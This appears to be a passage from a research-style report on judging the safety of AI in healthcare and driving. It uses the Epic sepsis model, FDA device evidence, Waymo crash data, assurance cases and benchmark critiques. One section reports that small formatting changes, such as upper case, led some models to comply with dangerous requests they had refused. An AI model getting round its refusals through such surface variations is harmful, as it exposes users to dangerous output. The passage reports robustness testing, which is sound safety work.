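Some findings should still hold after an update because they are about patients rather than the model. If a trial showed that patients often ignore the third paragraph of a reply, they would probably do the same with the next model. The company could run one full trial and then, after each update, a smaller one that measured only the weak points, such as how often the assistant obtained the decisive symptom and how often users could repeat the advice correctly. The smaller trials could use scripted scenarios,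 as the Oxford researchers did, so that bad advice would harm nobody. The company would still have to justify assuming that the update had created no new weak point.

Rare harms are a harder problem. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs about

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

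people in each group. If the triage assistant raised the share of people choosing the right action from 44% to 54%, 390 people per group would be enough to detect it. If it doubled the rate of fatal delays from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, the company would need about 235,000 per group, more than four times as many as in the Swedish trial. A trial of ordinary size could therefore find a clear average benefit and miss a doubling of deaths, which would show up, if at all, only in the records of the product in use.

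## What records of deployed systems show

Records of a product in use can cover far more people than a trial, but someone still has to judge what they measure. For example, the developer of a program that predicts sepsis in hospital patients got very different results from patient records than outside researchers did.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection. One in three patients who die in hospital has it, and treatment depends on recognizing it early. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The AUROC measures how well the scores separate patients with sepsis from those without it.

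Researchers at the university then tested the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital and published the results in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). They found an AUROC of 0.63, where 0.5 is chance. With the alert threshold at a score of 6, the counts were:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
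| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of sepsis cases even though it raised an alert in 18% of all stays. Only 12% of its alerts were correct, so clinicians would have had to check about eight patients to find one case. Most of the correct alerts added little, because 660 of the 843 patients correctly flagged received antibiotics in time anyway.

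The researchers traced the gap to how Epic had defined sepsis. Its developers identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals and departments use inconsistently. They also dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. The model therefore learned to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis, and doctors miss some cases. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that the model also used antibiotics as an input, so a score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection. The Michigan team excluded scores generated after a clinician had acted.

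Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic disputed the findings. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition. Both figures can be correct, but a hospital that wants early warnings needs the Michigan figure, because an alert is little use once the doctor has acted. In a later Michigan study, researchers used only data from before patients had any tests or treatment for sepsis and found that the model did no better than chance, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024).

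In 2022 Epic released a second version, which each hospital can adjust using its own past patients. Wong and colleagues evaluated it in live use at four US health systems, over 227,091 patient visits. For each system, they set the alert threshold at the score that caught 60% of sepsis cases:

| Health system | AUROC | Threshold score | Correct share of alerts | Sepsis cases excluded for lack of a usable score |
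|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site and roughly matched or exceeded Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. But each hospital still has to run its own check of the threshold. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. The old version's AUROC on the same patients ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, so Epic's original claim may have been about right for some hospitals.

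The last column matters because Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available. Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour and had no blood count. Counting those patients as missed lowers the share of sepsis cases the model detected at Michigan from 60% to about 42%.

Results also depend on whether evaluators count hospital stays or individual predictions. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the second version had an AUROC of 0.86 when each hospital stay counted once, but 0.62 when every prediction counted separately. Counting every prediction also showed about 24 false alerts for each true one. A hospital deciding whether its staff could cope with the alerts would need the per-prediction figures.

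By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the first. Wong and colleagues did not study whether the alerts saved lives.

### Registered trials of 1,357 devices

Few medical AI products have had this much outside scrutiny. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked for trials of every AI device that the FDA had authorised up to 5 December 2025, and found registered trials for 34 of the 1,357 (2.5%). Twelve of the 34 had posted results and 12 had a peer-reviewed publication. Only three had a trial whose main outcome was something patients would notice, such as death, serious illness or quality of life. For 28, the main outcome was diagnostic accuracy or another indirect measure.

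The researchers first searched PubMed, a database of medical papers, for the names of devices and manufacturers together with terms such as "mortality" and "readmission". They then used a program to extract trial registration numbers from the FDA's summary page for each device, and checked the results by hand. Finally, they searched PubMed for papers that cited those numbers.

This method can miss trials that began after clearance, because their numbers would not be in a summary written earlier. Abulibdeh and colleagues concede that they could not read every summary in full, did not search systematically for unregistered studies, and had no access to companies' internal studies. The abstract describes all 34 trials as prospective, but a table in the paper lists four as retrospective.

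Broader definitions of evidence give higher counts. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined the FDA's summaries for 691 devices and found prospective data for 53 and randomised trials for only six. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found some kind of clinical performance study for 505 of 903 devices. Many AI devices have had some clinical testing, but very few have public evidence that they improve patients' health.

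ASCO AI in Oncology's *FDA-Cleared AI Faces an Evidence Gap* (2026) stresses that the findings do not indicate that devices without outcome trials are unsafe or ineffective. Most devices reached the market through the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, usually without a new trial. For some devices, such as software that measures the size of a heart chamber as accurately as a technician does, a trial that counted deaths might add little. The review also had no comparison group of devices without AI, so it can't show whether AI devices have less evidence than others.

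### Recalls and missing validation

Recall records offer a rough test of whether devices with less evidence go wrong more often. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall database. Companies had recalled 60 of the devices, in 182 recall events. About 43% of the events came within a year of clearance. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high (interval 1.6 to 4.7) for devices with no reported clinical validation, after adjustment for manufacturer type, clearance period and medical specialty.

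Other differences between the devices could explain part of this. Some AI devices are software alone, while others include a scanner or other equipment that can break or overheat. In the data that Ren and colleagues used, companies had recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware and 2.1% of software-only devices. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for whether a device included hardware, and 27 of their 182 recall events concerned physical or biochemical hazards.

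Sales are another possible confounder. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices in Lee and colleagues' study but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. But a large company's device may also have more users, which makes it more likely that someone will find a fault, whereas a faulty device that nobody uses will rarely be recalled.

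Before adjustment, Ren and colleagues found recall rates of 7.8% for devices without a clinical study, 2.6% for those with one, and 7.2% for those where this information was missing. After adjusting for hardware and many other characteristics, they estimated that a device with missing information had, at any given time, 1.39 times the recall risk of a device with a study. The interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so there may be no difference. They still count missing information as a risk factor because their rule required only an 80% probability that the true ratio was above 1.

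Their model may also have adjusted for too much. It accounted for problems that users and manufacturers had reported with each device. If poor testing causes these problems and they lead to recalls, adjusting for them hides part of the effect of poor testing. A link between missing validation and recalls is plausible, but neither study can establish how large it is or whether better testing would have prevented the recalls.

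### Waymo's crash record

Driverless taxis are easier to judge from their records. Serious crashes are hard to miss, operators must report them to the federal government, and there is a natural comparison in the human drivers in the same cities. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, publishes the most detailed figures. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Its rates of crashes in which anyone was injured, per million miles, were:

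| Area | Waymo | Human baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All areas | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

For crashes with a serious injury or death, the reduction was 95%. That is about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Chance could have affected so small a count, but the reduction would still be at least 85% if the baseline is right.

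Waymo's rate varies fairly little between cities, while the human baseline varies more than threefold, so the size of Waymo's advantage depends heavily on the baseline. To calculate the baseline, Waymo starts with police-reported crashes and total miles driven in each area, counting only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways. It then gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because some streets are more dangerous than others. For injury crashes, it also uses a national estimate that 32% are never reported to the police, and so multiplies the reported number by 1/0.68, or about 1.47. Without this correction, the overall baseline would be about 2.56, and Waymo's rate would be 74% below the baseline instead of 82%. Waymo acknowledges that under-reporting may differ between cities, but no plausible correction would remove its advantage.

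Waymo has to report very minor contacts that a human driver would never mention to the police. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which car insurers fund, therefore read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving highly automated vehicles from 2021 to 2024. They kept the 22% that they judged a reasonable person would have reported. Carrier Management (2026) reports that 64 of these involved driverless Waymo cars, over about 50 million miles. According to Smart Cities Dive, this gives 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers.

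Their judgements were subjective, but errors in them are unlikely to explain the result. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 203 crashes in 50 million miles. The researchers would have had to wrongly dismiss around 140 reportable crashes to hide a Waymo rate as high as the human one. The result was weaker for individual cities. *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (Axios, 2026) reports a reduction of 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and a slightly higher rate than humans in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's own figure of 90% for San Francisco does not contradict this, because it covers injury crashes and uses a longer period and a different baseline. Still, a reader who saw only one of the San Francisco figures would be misled about how certain it is.

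The IIHS study is only partly independent, because its mileage figures come from Waymo. No national rule requires companies to publish their mileage, and Waymo was the only company with figures the researchers could use. They judged 50 crashes involving Cruise, a former competitor, to be reportable, but could not calculate a crash rate. The evidence therefore concerns Waymo, not driverless cars in general. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) note in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that an operator's records are often the only ones complete enough for a fair comparison, but that the operator has an interest in the outcome.

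Quartz (2026) reports that analysts also have reservations because the cars use only urban roads that Waymo has already mapped and because catastrophic crashes are rare. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a company's cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that their death rate was no higher than that of human drivers, so Waymo's record is much stronger evidence about injuries than about deaths. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS president David Harkey calls the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", a claim that stays close to the evidence.

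### What operating data leave out

The triage company would find it harder to produce a record like Waymo's, because a crash usually leaves damage and an official report, while a patient who wrongly stays at home may never contact the company again. Hospital definitions of an outcome can also hide missed cases. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered a culture test and given antibiotics. If both the model and the doctors missed a case, the patient would be counted as not having sepsis and the model as correct not to raise an alert.

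Under-reporting affects comparisons most when one side reports more fully than the other. Waymo corrects for this in its injury figures, and IIHS did so by discarding minor incidents. A change in reporting rules can also affect the counts. In June 2025 the US road safety regulator raised the threshold for reporting crashes of automated vehicles, so reports could have fallen afterwards even if the cars were no safer. Reports of harm from the triage assistant would be difficult to interpret without the number of conversations, because ten complaints could mean one in every 1,000 conversations or one in a million.

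Selective use can even reverse a comparison. Suppose the assistant harms patients at twice the rate of a nurse line, for both mild and serious complaints, but people with serious complaints mostly ring the nurse:

| | Harms per 10,000 mild cases | Harms per 10,000 serious cases | Share of cases that are serious | Harms per 10,000 cases overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 2 | 40 | 5% | 3.9 |
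| Nurse line | 1 | 20 | 40% | 8.6 |

The assistant looks less than half as dangerous as the nurse line, although every patient would be safer ringing the nurse. The company could correct the comparison by reporting mild and serious cases separately, much as Waymo adjusts for the streets its cars use. But it can adjust only for differences it has recorded, so the comparison may still be wrong if patients who seem equally ill differ in some other way, such as whether a relative can drive them to hospital.

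A system can also change the outcomes used to evaluate it. Suppose a sepsis model raises 1,000 alerts and 150 of the patients have sepsis. The alerts prompt doctors to order cultures and antibiotics for some of the others. If 40 of those patients also have failing organs for another reason, they will meet the study's definition of sepsis, and the share of alerts counted as correct will rise from 15% to 19%. Early treatment lowers that share. If it prevents organ damage in 50 of the 150 patients with sepsis, they will no longer meet the definition, and their alerts will count as false even though those alerts helped most.

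Wong and colleagues considered this problem and found that recorded sepsis rates did not change after the second version arrived. This is only partly reassuring, because all four health systems had already been using alerts from the first version, and the rate would also have stayed the same if both versions had inflated the number of cases equally. The researchers would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts. The triage company could avoid the problem by running a shadow deployment before launch, when no patient would yet have seen the assistant's advice.

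Long records can also hide a recent change. Waymo's total combines several years of driving, and the company is adding about 50 million miles a quarter. If a software update doubled its injury crash rate, the overall figure after three months would rise only from 0.67 to about 0.77 per million miles, still 79% below the human baseline. Someone would have to examine the new miles separately to notice the change.

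Performance can also deteriorate without an update, because patients, diseases and working practices change. This drift takes longer to detect when harms are rare. Suppose the triage assistant handles 20,000 conversations a week and gives dangerous advice in 1 out of 10,000, or about eight times in four weeks. The company investigates if it counts 14 or more cases in four weeks, which would happen by chance about 3% of the time if the rate had not changed. If the rate doubles, the company has about a 73% chance of noticing in the first four weeks. But if it learns of only a quarter of the cases, it will see two on average in a normal four weeks and four after the rate doubles. If it then investigates at five cases, which gives a similar rate of false alarms, its chance of noticing falls to about 37%.

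Even without knowing what happened to patients, the company can track the share of users the assistant sends to hospital, the languages users write in and how often the assistant defers to a nurse. A sudden change in any of these would justify a check, though it wouldn't show whether the advice had got worse. Records are also the best way to find faults that no one thought to test for. A single well-documented case can prove that a dangerous failure is possible, though it is harder to estimate how often it happens.

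Lin and colleagues propose that anyone who uses such data for a comparison first write an "evaluation contract" stating the ability in question, the outcome measured, the number of opportunities for that outcome, the conditions of use, how the data arose and the comparison being made. They illustrate the idea with driving data but have not tested whether it improves decisions. For the triage assistant, the company would at least have to say how it finds out about patients who never return.

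### Plans for monitoring in hospitals

On 30 September 2025 the FDA requested public comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. According to a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *FDA Seeks Input On Real-World Performance Of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), the agency asked about performance measures, data sources, monitoring tools, how people interact with the devices and what should trigger a reassessment. The comment period closed on 1 December 2025, and the request set no new requirements. Whether monitoring after sale could replace some of the evidence now needed before sale is a separate question for regulators.

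ECRI, a nonprofit that works on patient safety, has an FDA contract to help develop a way of evaluating AI devices in hospitals over time. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI's president, Marcus Schabacker, announced the contract in November 2026 but did not give its value, a timetable or the names of any hospitals. The project is at an early stage, and ECRI is looking for US hospitals to take part. ECRI has also extended its network for reporting medical device problems to cover AI, and has begun to receive reports.

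The two efforts could complement each other, since the network can reveal new kinds of failure while the hospital project could measure how often failures occur. The project's findings will depend heavily on which hospitals volunteer, because the Epic results varied widely among just four health systems, and hospitals that join may be better than most at supervising AI. Schabacker also wants hospitals to decide, before introducing a device, who has the authority to switch it off, and to audit how often the clinicians who review its output catch serious errors. A hospital that records only that a clinician looked at each result cannot tell whether the review works.

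## How the evidence is combined into a decision

By this stage the triage company could have a file containing a benchmark score, a check of the answer key, logs from a shadow deployment and a trial with members of the public. Someone at the regulator has to decide from this file whether to approve the system, reject it or grant a narrower permission. Engineers in aviation, rail and nuclear power often organise such evidence as an assurance case, or safety case. *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* (Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues, 2026), which concerns the approval of AI safety components in machinery, uses a standard definition of an assurance case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment.

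An assurance case consists of claims about the system, evidence, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claims. Its author splits a broad claim into narrower ones until evidence can settle each directly. A careful author also writes down the assumptions and any remaining doubts.

### An assurance case for the triage assistant

Suppose the company's main claim is that adults at home can safely use version 3 of the assistant to decide how urgently to seek care. A short case for it might look like this:

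| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The reference answers are right | Blind second marking by clinicians | The clinicians share no mistaken rule | Hospital records confirm few of the answers |
| 2. The advice is right on written cases | Benchmark score of 950 out of 1,000 | No cases leaked into training | The cases came from textbooks |
| 3. The advice is right on patients' own messages | Shadow deployment at a nurse line | The assistant's users write like the nurse line's | Few messages came from people writing in a second language |
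| 4. Patients understand the advice and act on it | Randomised trial with the public | The trial tested the version on sale | Volunteers were healthy and followed scripts |
| 5. Lethal advice occurs in fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations | Test of 600 emergencies with none missed | 2% of conversations are emergencies, and only a missed emergency can be lethal | The test may lack some rare emergencies |
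| 6. Patients do better with the assistant than without it | The same trial's control group | Choosing the right level of care improves health | The trial was too small to detect rare deaths |

The benchmark directly supports only the second claim. A very low score would have been enough to make the whole case fail, but a high score barely affects four of the other five claims. It provides, at best, a loose upper bound for the remaining one.

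Locherer and colleagues want an assessor to be able to examine claims, arguments and evidence in isolation, without retesting the whole system. This would save a lot of work, and they note that Europe may have too few notified bodies for AI safety components. But Reynolds's point about inferences that do not connect applies here. If the shadow deployment used version 2 and the trial used version 3, then even if each study were sound, the case would need a further claim, with its own evidence, that the update did not change the advice. Missing claims are the hardest fault to see in a table like this one, which, for example, contains nothing about a teenager who uses a parent's account.

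A company can also use an assurance case to decide what to monitor after launch. Locherer and colleagues recommend safety performance indicators, which check whether a claim in the case still holds. For a system that detects people near a machine, an indicator might trigger an alert if the system misses someone in more than five successive video frames. The triage company could track the share of conversations that are emergencies. If that share were 6% instead of 2%, the bound in the fifth claim would rise from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000, even if the assistant had not changed.

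### Looking for reasons the case is wrong

The company writes its assurance case to win approval, so it has an incentive to collect favourable evidence. Reviewers are also prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence that supports a conclusion they already have in mind. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that asking people to show that a system is safe encourages this bias. Instead, she proposed that they look for ways it could be unsafe.

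The standard example of a flawed safety case is that of a Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the safety case had missed the dangers that caused the loss. He blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because the type had been flying for over 30 years. Assessors could easily make the same assumption about a chatbot that millions of people already use, though one accident can't show how often safety cases fail.

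One countermeasure is to search for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt part of the argument. *Eliminative Argumentation* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2015) distinguishes defeaters that attack a claim, the evidence for it, or the inference from the evidence to the claim. A confirmed report that the assistant told a stroke patient to rest would count directly against the claim that its advice is safe. If 300 benchmark cases were found to have leaked, that would undermine the evidence. If the benchmark used textbook cases that mention every relevant symptom, the score would still be valid, but the inference from it to real patients would be weaker.

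In their scheme, confidence grows as reviewers eliminate defeaters (reasons to doubt the case), and they report it as a count, such as eight out of ten. That count doesn't mean the system is 80% likely to be safe, because the two remaining defeaters could be the most serious. The count also leaves out doubts that nobody has raised. A regulator could improve the list by having a separate team attack the case and requiring the company to publish each defeater with its answer.

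### Whether to put a number on confidence

Some doubt always remains, and several researchers have proposed ways to calculate how much. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence: Its Role in Dependability Cases for Risk Assessment*, show why the amount matters. Suppose a reviewer has confidence $1-x$ that the chance of failure on each use is at most $y$, and can say nothing more. The probability of failure on the next use could then be as high as

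$$x+y-xy.$$

If she is 95% confident that the triage assistant gives lethal advice in at most 1 in 10,000 conversations, the worst-case chance of lethal advice in a conversation is about 5%, because she has a 5% chance of being wrong, and if she is wrong, the assistant might always fail. She can surely rule out an assistant that always fails. If she is certain that the rate is at most 1 in 100, the worst case falls to about 6 in 10,000, which is still six times the rate in the claim, and most of it comes from her 5% doubt. Conservative Bayesian inference uses the same kind of worst-case reasoning to update a belief with test results.

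A case with several claims needs a rule for combining them. If the main claim requires all of $n$ supporting claims to be true, and $P(A_i)$ is the reviewer's confidence in claim $i$, then

$$P(A_1\wedge\dots\wedge A_n)\ \ge\ 1-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(1-P(A_i)\bigr).$$

If she is 95% confident in each of the six triage claims, her confidence that all six are true could be as low as 70%. If the doubts are independent, it is 74%.

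A second, separate line of evidence for a claim usually increases confidence in it. In *The Use of Multilegged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (2007), Littlewood and Wright modelled a safety claim that rested on testing and then added an argument from verification. In one plausible example, the second argument cut the doubt to a third. In others, an entirely favourable second argument reduced confidence. Similarly, if an AI grader approved all 30,000 answers from the triage company's assistant, the reviewer might start to suspect the grader.

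The main criticism of such calculations is Graydon and Holloway's *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2017). They examined 12 techniques and produced implausible results by altering the proponents' published examples. They also objected that proponents rarely tested their techniques in experiments or against historical cases, and mostly offered one worked example with a reasonable-looking answer. Simple averaging can hide missing evidence. If the triage case gives equal weight to 20 kinds of emergency, and the company has perfect evidence for 19 and none for heart attacks, the average is still 95%.

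In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) respond that reviewers should first decide whether the argument is logically sound, with every step justified and every known defeater answered, and only then attach probabilities. A case with no evidence on heart attacks would fail at the first stage, however high its average. They also favour adding up doubts, as in the formula above, which is more cautious than averaging.

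This deals with the worst counterexamples but does not meet the demand for validation. Someone still has to supply the 95% figure for each claim, and structured elicitation can reveal overconfidence only on questions whose answers are known. The numbers seem more useful for deciding what to investigate next than as a pass mark. If doubling the reviewer's doubt about whether patients follow the advice would change the decision, but doubling her doubt about the answer key would not, the company should spend its money on a better trial.

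### From the strength of the case to the permitted use

An assurance case normally starts from the use that the company wants and ends with a judgement on whether the argument is good enough. The Validity Case, which Mukundan and colleagues propose, makes the permitted use depend on which claim the evidence supports. The institution that relies on the system must state that claim, defend the measurements and assumptions behind it, explain why the evidence applies to these people, and name who can suspend use. An assessor then reaches one of four findings, each with its own consequence:

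| Finding | Consequence | Possible triage example |
|---|---|---|
| The claim has no defensible meaning | Reformulate or withdraw it | "Thinks like a doctor" |
| The claim is meaningful but the evidence is insufficient | Get more evidence, narrow the use or withhold reliance | "Safe for patients alone at home", with no trial |
| The evidence supports a limited use | Permit only that use, with monitoring | Drafting advice for a nurse to approve |
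| The evidence contradicts the claim, or an important assumption fails | Suspend the affected use and reconsider past decisions | Records show missed strokes |

Limits on use must appear in the software and in staff procedures, because a restriction recorded only in technical documents may have no effect. If the triage assistant is approved only for use with a nurse, the software could withhold all advice until a nurse has signed it off. Mukundan and colleagues also reject averaging the strengths and weaknesses of the evidence into one risk score, which is the flaw in the heart attack example.

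When the evidence fits more than one explanation, experts ask whether the proposed action would be justified under each. In the earlier shadow deployment, the assistant chose the emergency room for twice as many callers as the nurses did, either because the assistant was overcautious or because the nurses were missing cases. A supervised pilot would be reasonable in either case, but an immediate public launch could be reasonable only if the nurses were missing cases.

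The Validity Case is still a proposal, and Mukundan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether assessors using it would reach consistent decisions. The Validity Case gives a regulator more options than approval or refusal, as does the FDA's drug draft, which lets a company narrow a model's use. An assurance case exposes gaps between one piece of evidence and the next better than the Validity Case does. A regulator could ask for an assurance case and use the four findings to decide what to permit.

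### The case against benchmark-based regulation

Both methods assume that a benchmark can provide some evidence. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) argue that performance on safety benchmarks does not indicate how a system will behave after deployment, and that rules based on it will lead to unsafe products being certified. They contrast benchmarks with crash tests. Engineers know which physical factors determine the result of a crash, so they can infer that a car that withstands one at 100 km/h should also withstand one at a lower speed. Nobody has a comparable theory of what determines a language model's answer, so nobody can say which untested situations a benchmark result covers.

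An experiment supporting the argument tested 11 open models on 160 dangerous requests from a safety benchmark. Each model received 20 versions of every request, with small changes to the formatting and the surrounding instructions, and another language model judged the 35,200 responses. Even switching from lower to upper case led some models to comply with requests they had otherwise refused. For most models, the safety score varied by at least five percentage points between the best and worst versions, and for Mixtral 8x7B by as much as 20.

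The five-point figure is less alarming than the examples. It is a difference of eight requests out of 160 between the best and worst of 20 versions. A model that responded to 18 requests as if by coin toss, and to the rest consistently, would show a range of about that size. Mixtral's 20-point range is much harder to dismiss. All 11 models were fairly small, with at most 70 billion parameters, so the leading models of 2026 may be more consistent.

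The experiment also counts against its own conclusion, because Stanovsky and colleagues found the weakness by running a benchmark with varied wording. The FDA's proposed robustness element would have companies do much the same. Crash tests are also less different than the comparison suggests. In 2012 IIHS introduced a test in which only a quarter of a car's front strikes the barrier. Only three of the first 11 models did acceptably, although cars of that kind generally did well in the older test. Regulators and insurers responded by keeping the tests and adding to them.

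Evidence of safety does not always require a theory of how the system works. Doctors prescribe some medicines whose mechanism is poorly understood because trials show that they help. Mukundan and colleagues point out that a randomised trial can likewise show that an AI system improves an outcome without explaining its internal workings. Random sampling can also put an upper limit on the failure rate, provided the cases come from the population that will use the product.

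That proviso is Stanovsky and colleagues' strongest point. Mukundan and colleagues agree that in an open-ended conversation, what a user types next depends on the system's replies, the screen design and the user's own choices, so a test set may not represent any real population of conversations. They say a benchmark average can't serve as a guarantee for the intended use if nobody can justify the link between the two. They think a justification is more feasible in a narrow, fixed workflow. The argument in *Beyond Benchmarks* therefore rules out approving a system on a benchmark score alone, especially a general chatbot. It doesn't show that benchmarks are useless to regulators. A failed test is informative even without a theory linking the test to real use, since a product that gives lethal advice in a test can also give it to someone at home.

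Stanovsky and colleagues would replace benchmarks with two tiers of rules. High-risk systems, including those in healthcare, would need a human in the loop and audits of what they do in real use. Lower-risk systems would need warnings and disclaimers. But human oversight may also fail, and they want research on how to keep the human from approving outputs without checking them. Finding out whether a particular nurse catches the assistant's mistakes requires a test that contains known mistakes. Audits of real use find a fault only after patients have been exposed to it.

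### Trading evidence before sale for monitoring after it

The FDA has asked the public whether it should rely more on monitoring in the same way. According to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the agency is considering accepting more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. The monitoring could include repeating the benchmark against thresholds fixed in advance, having clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watching for declining performance. MedTech Dive reports that a pilot programme called TEMPO already lets companies collect data from real use while exempt from the usual authorisation before sale, and that one participant provides cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone with an AI voice agent.

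Innolitics argues strongly for the exchange. A study before sale tests one version on one population, months before launch, and the company must pay for it before earning any revenue. The consultancy says this expense can bankrupt a company. It also says that monitoring continues as long as the product is on sale and catches failures that no earlier study could predict. Its clients would benefit from the exchange, but the argument has some force because trials of language models quickly go out of date.

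The company gets sales sooner and patients with no good alternative get access sooner, but the first users bear most of the risk. Volunteers in a trial have agreed to take part in research, and those who follow scripts can't be harmed by bad advice. Early customers, however, may not realise that the company is still finding out whether its product is safe.

Whether launching before a full trial is worthwhile depends on how quickly the company would withdraw a bad product. Suppose the trial would take a year. Compared with what patients do now, a good assistant would prevent two serious harms a week and a bad one would cause 20. If the evidence so far gives an 80% chance that the assistant is good, the expected benefit of selling it during that year is about 83 harms prevented ($0.8\times2\times52$). The expected harm is four for each week that a bad assistant would stay on sale ($0.2\times20$).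 On average, launching early would therefore prevent more harms than it causes if the company would withdraw a bad assistant within about 21 weeks. If the chance that the assistant is good were only 50%, the limit would be about five weeks.

Suppose the company learns of only a quarter of the cases of harm and investigates once it knows of five. By then, a bad assistant will have harmed about 20 people. This takes one week at 20,000 conversations a week, and another six weeks of investigation and argument would add 120 more. Seven weeks is fast enough if the chance that the assistant is good is 80%, but too slow if it is 50%. Limiting the launch to a tenth of the users would not reduce the first 20 harms, because the company would still wait for five known cases before investigating. It would cut the harm during the next six weeks from 120 people to 12.

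Repeating the benchmark can show that the assistant has changed, but it will not reveal a fault that the benchmark originally missed. Clinicians who read 200 random conversations a week would take five weeks on average to find an error that occurs once in 1,000 conversations. If the assistant wrongly reassures people with early signs of cancer, the harm may take years to appear, and withdrawing the assistant then would be too late to help them.

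The company's incentives also change after launch, because it no longer has to produce evidence before it can earn anything, and a slow investigation lets it keep selling. The regulator could reduce this problem by stating in the approval what would trigger a suspension and who outside the company can order one. On those terms, the exchange looks reasonable for an assistant whose advice a nurse approves, because the nurse may catch errors before they reach a patient. It looks much less reasonable for an assistant that patients use alone at home, where the company is least likely to hear about errors.

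### A threshold met by expectation

AI developers also make safety decisions before they have the results. In November 2026 Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, declared that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI that speeds up AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the company meets this threshold if it observes or expects capabilities improving twice as fast as they otherwise would, with automated research plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the change. In its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 10 November, Anthropic based its determination on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The day before the filing, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet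 the threshold by itself.

The observed results were close to the threshold. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the acceleration below a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version was less certain and called a factor above two plausible. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read both versions and calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

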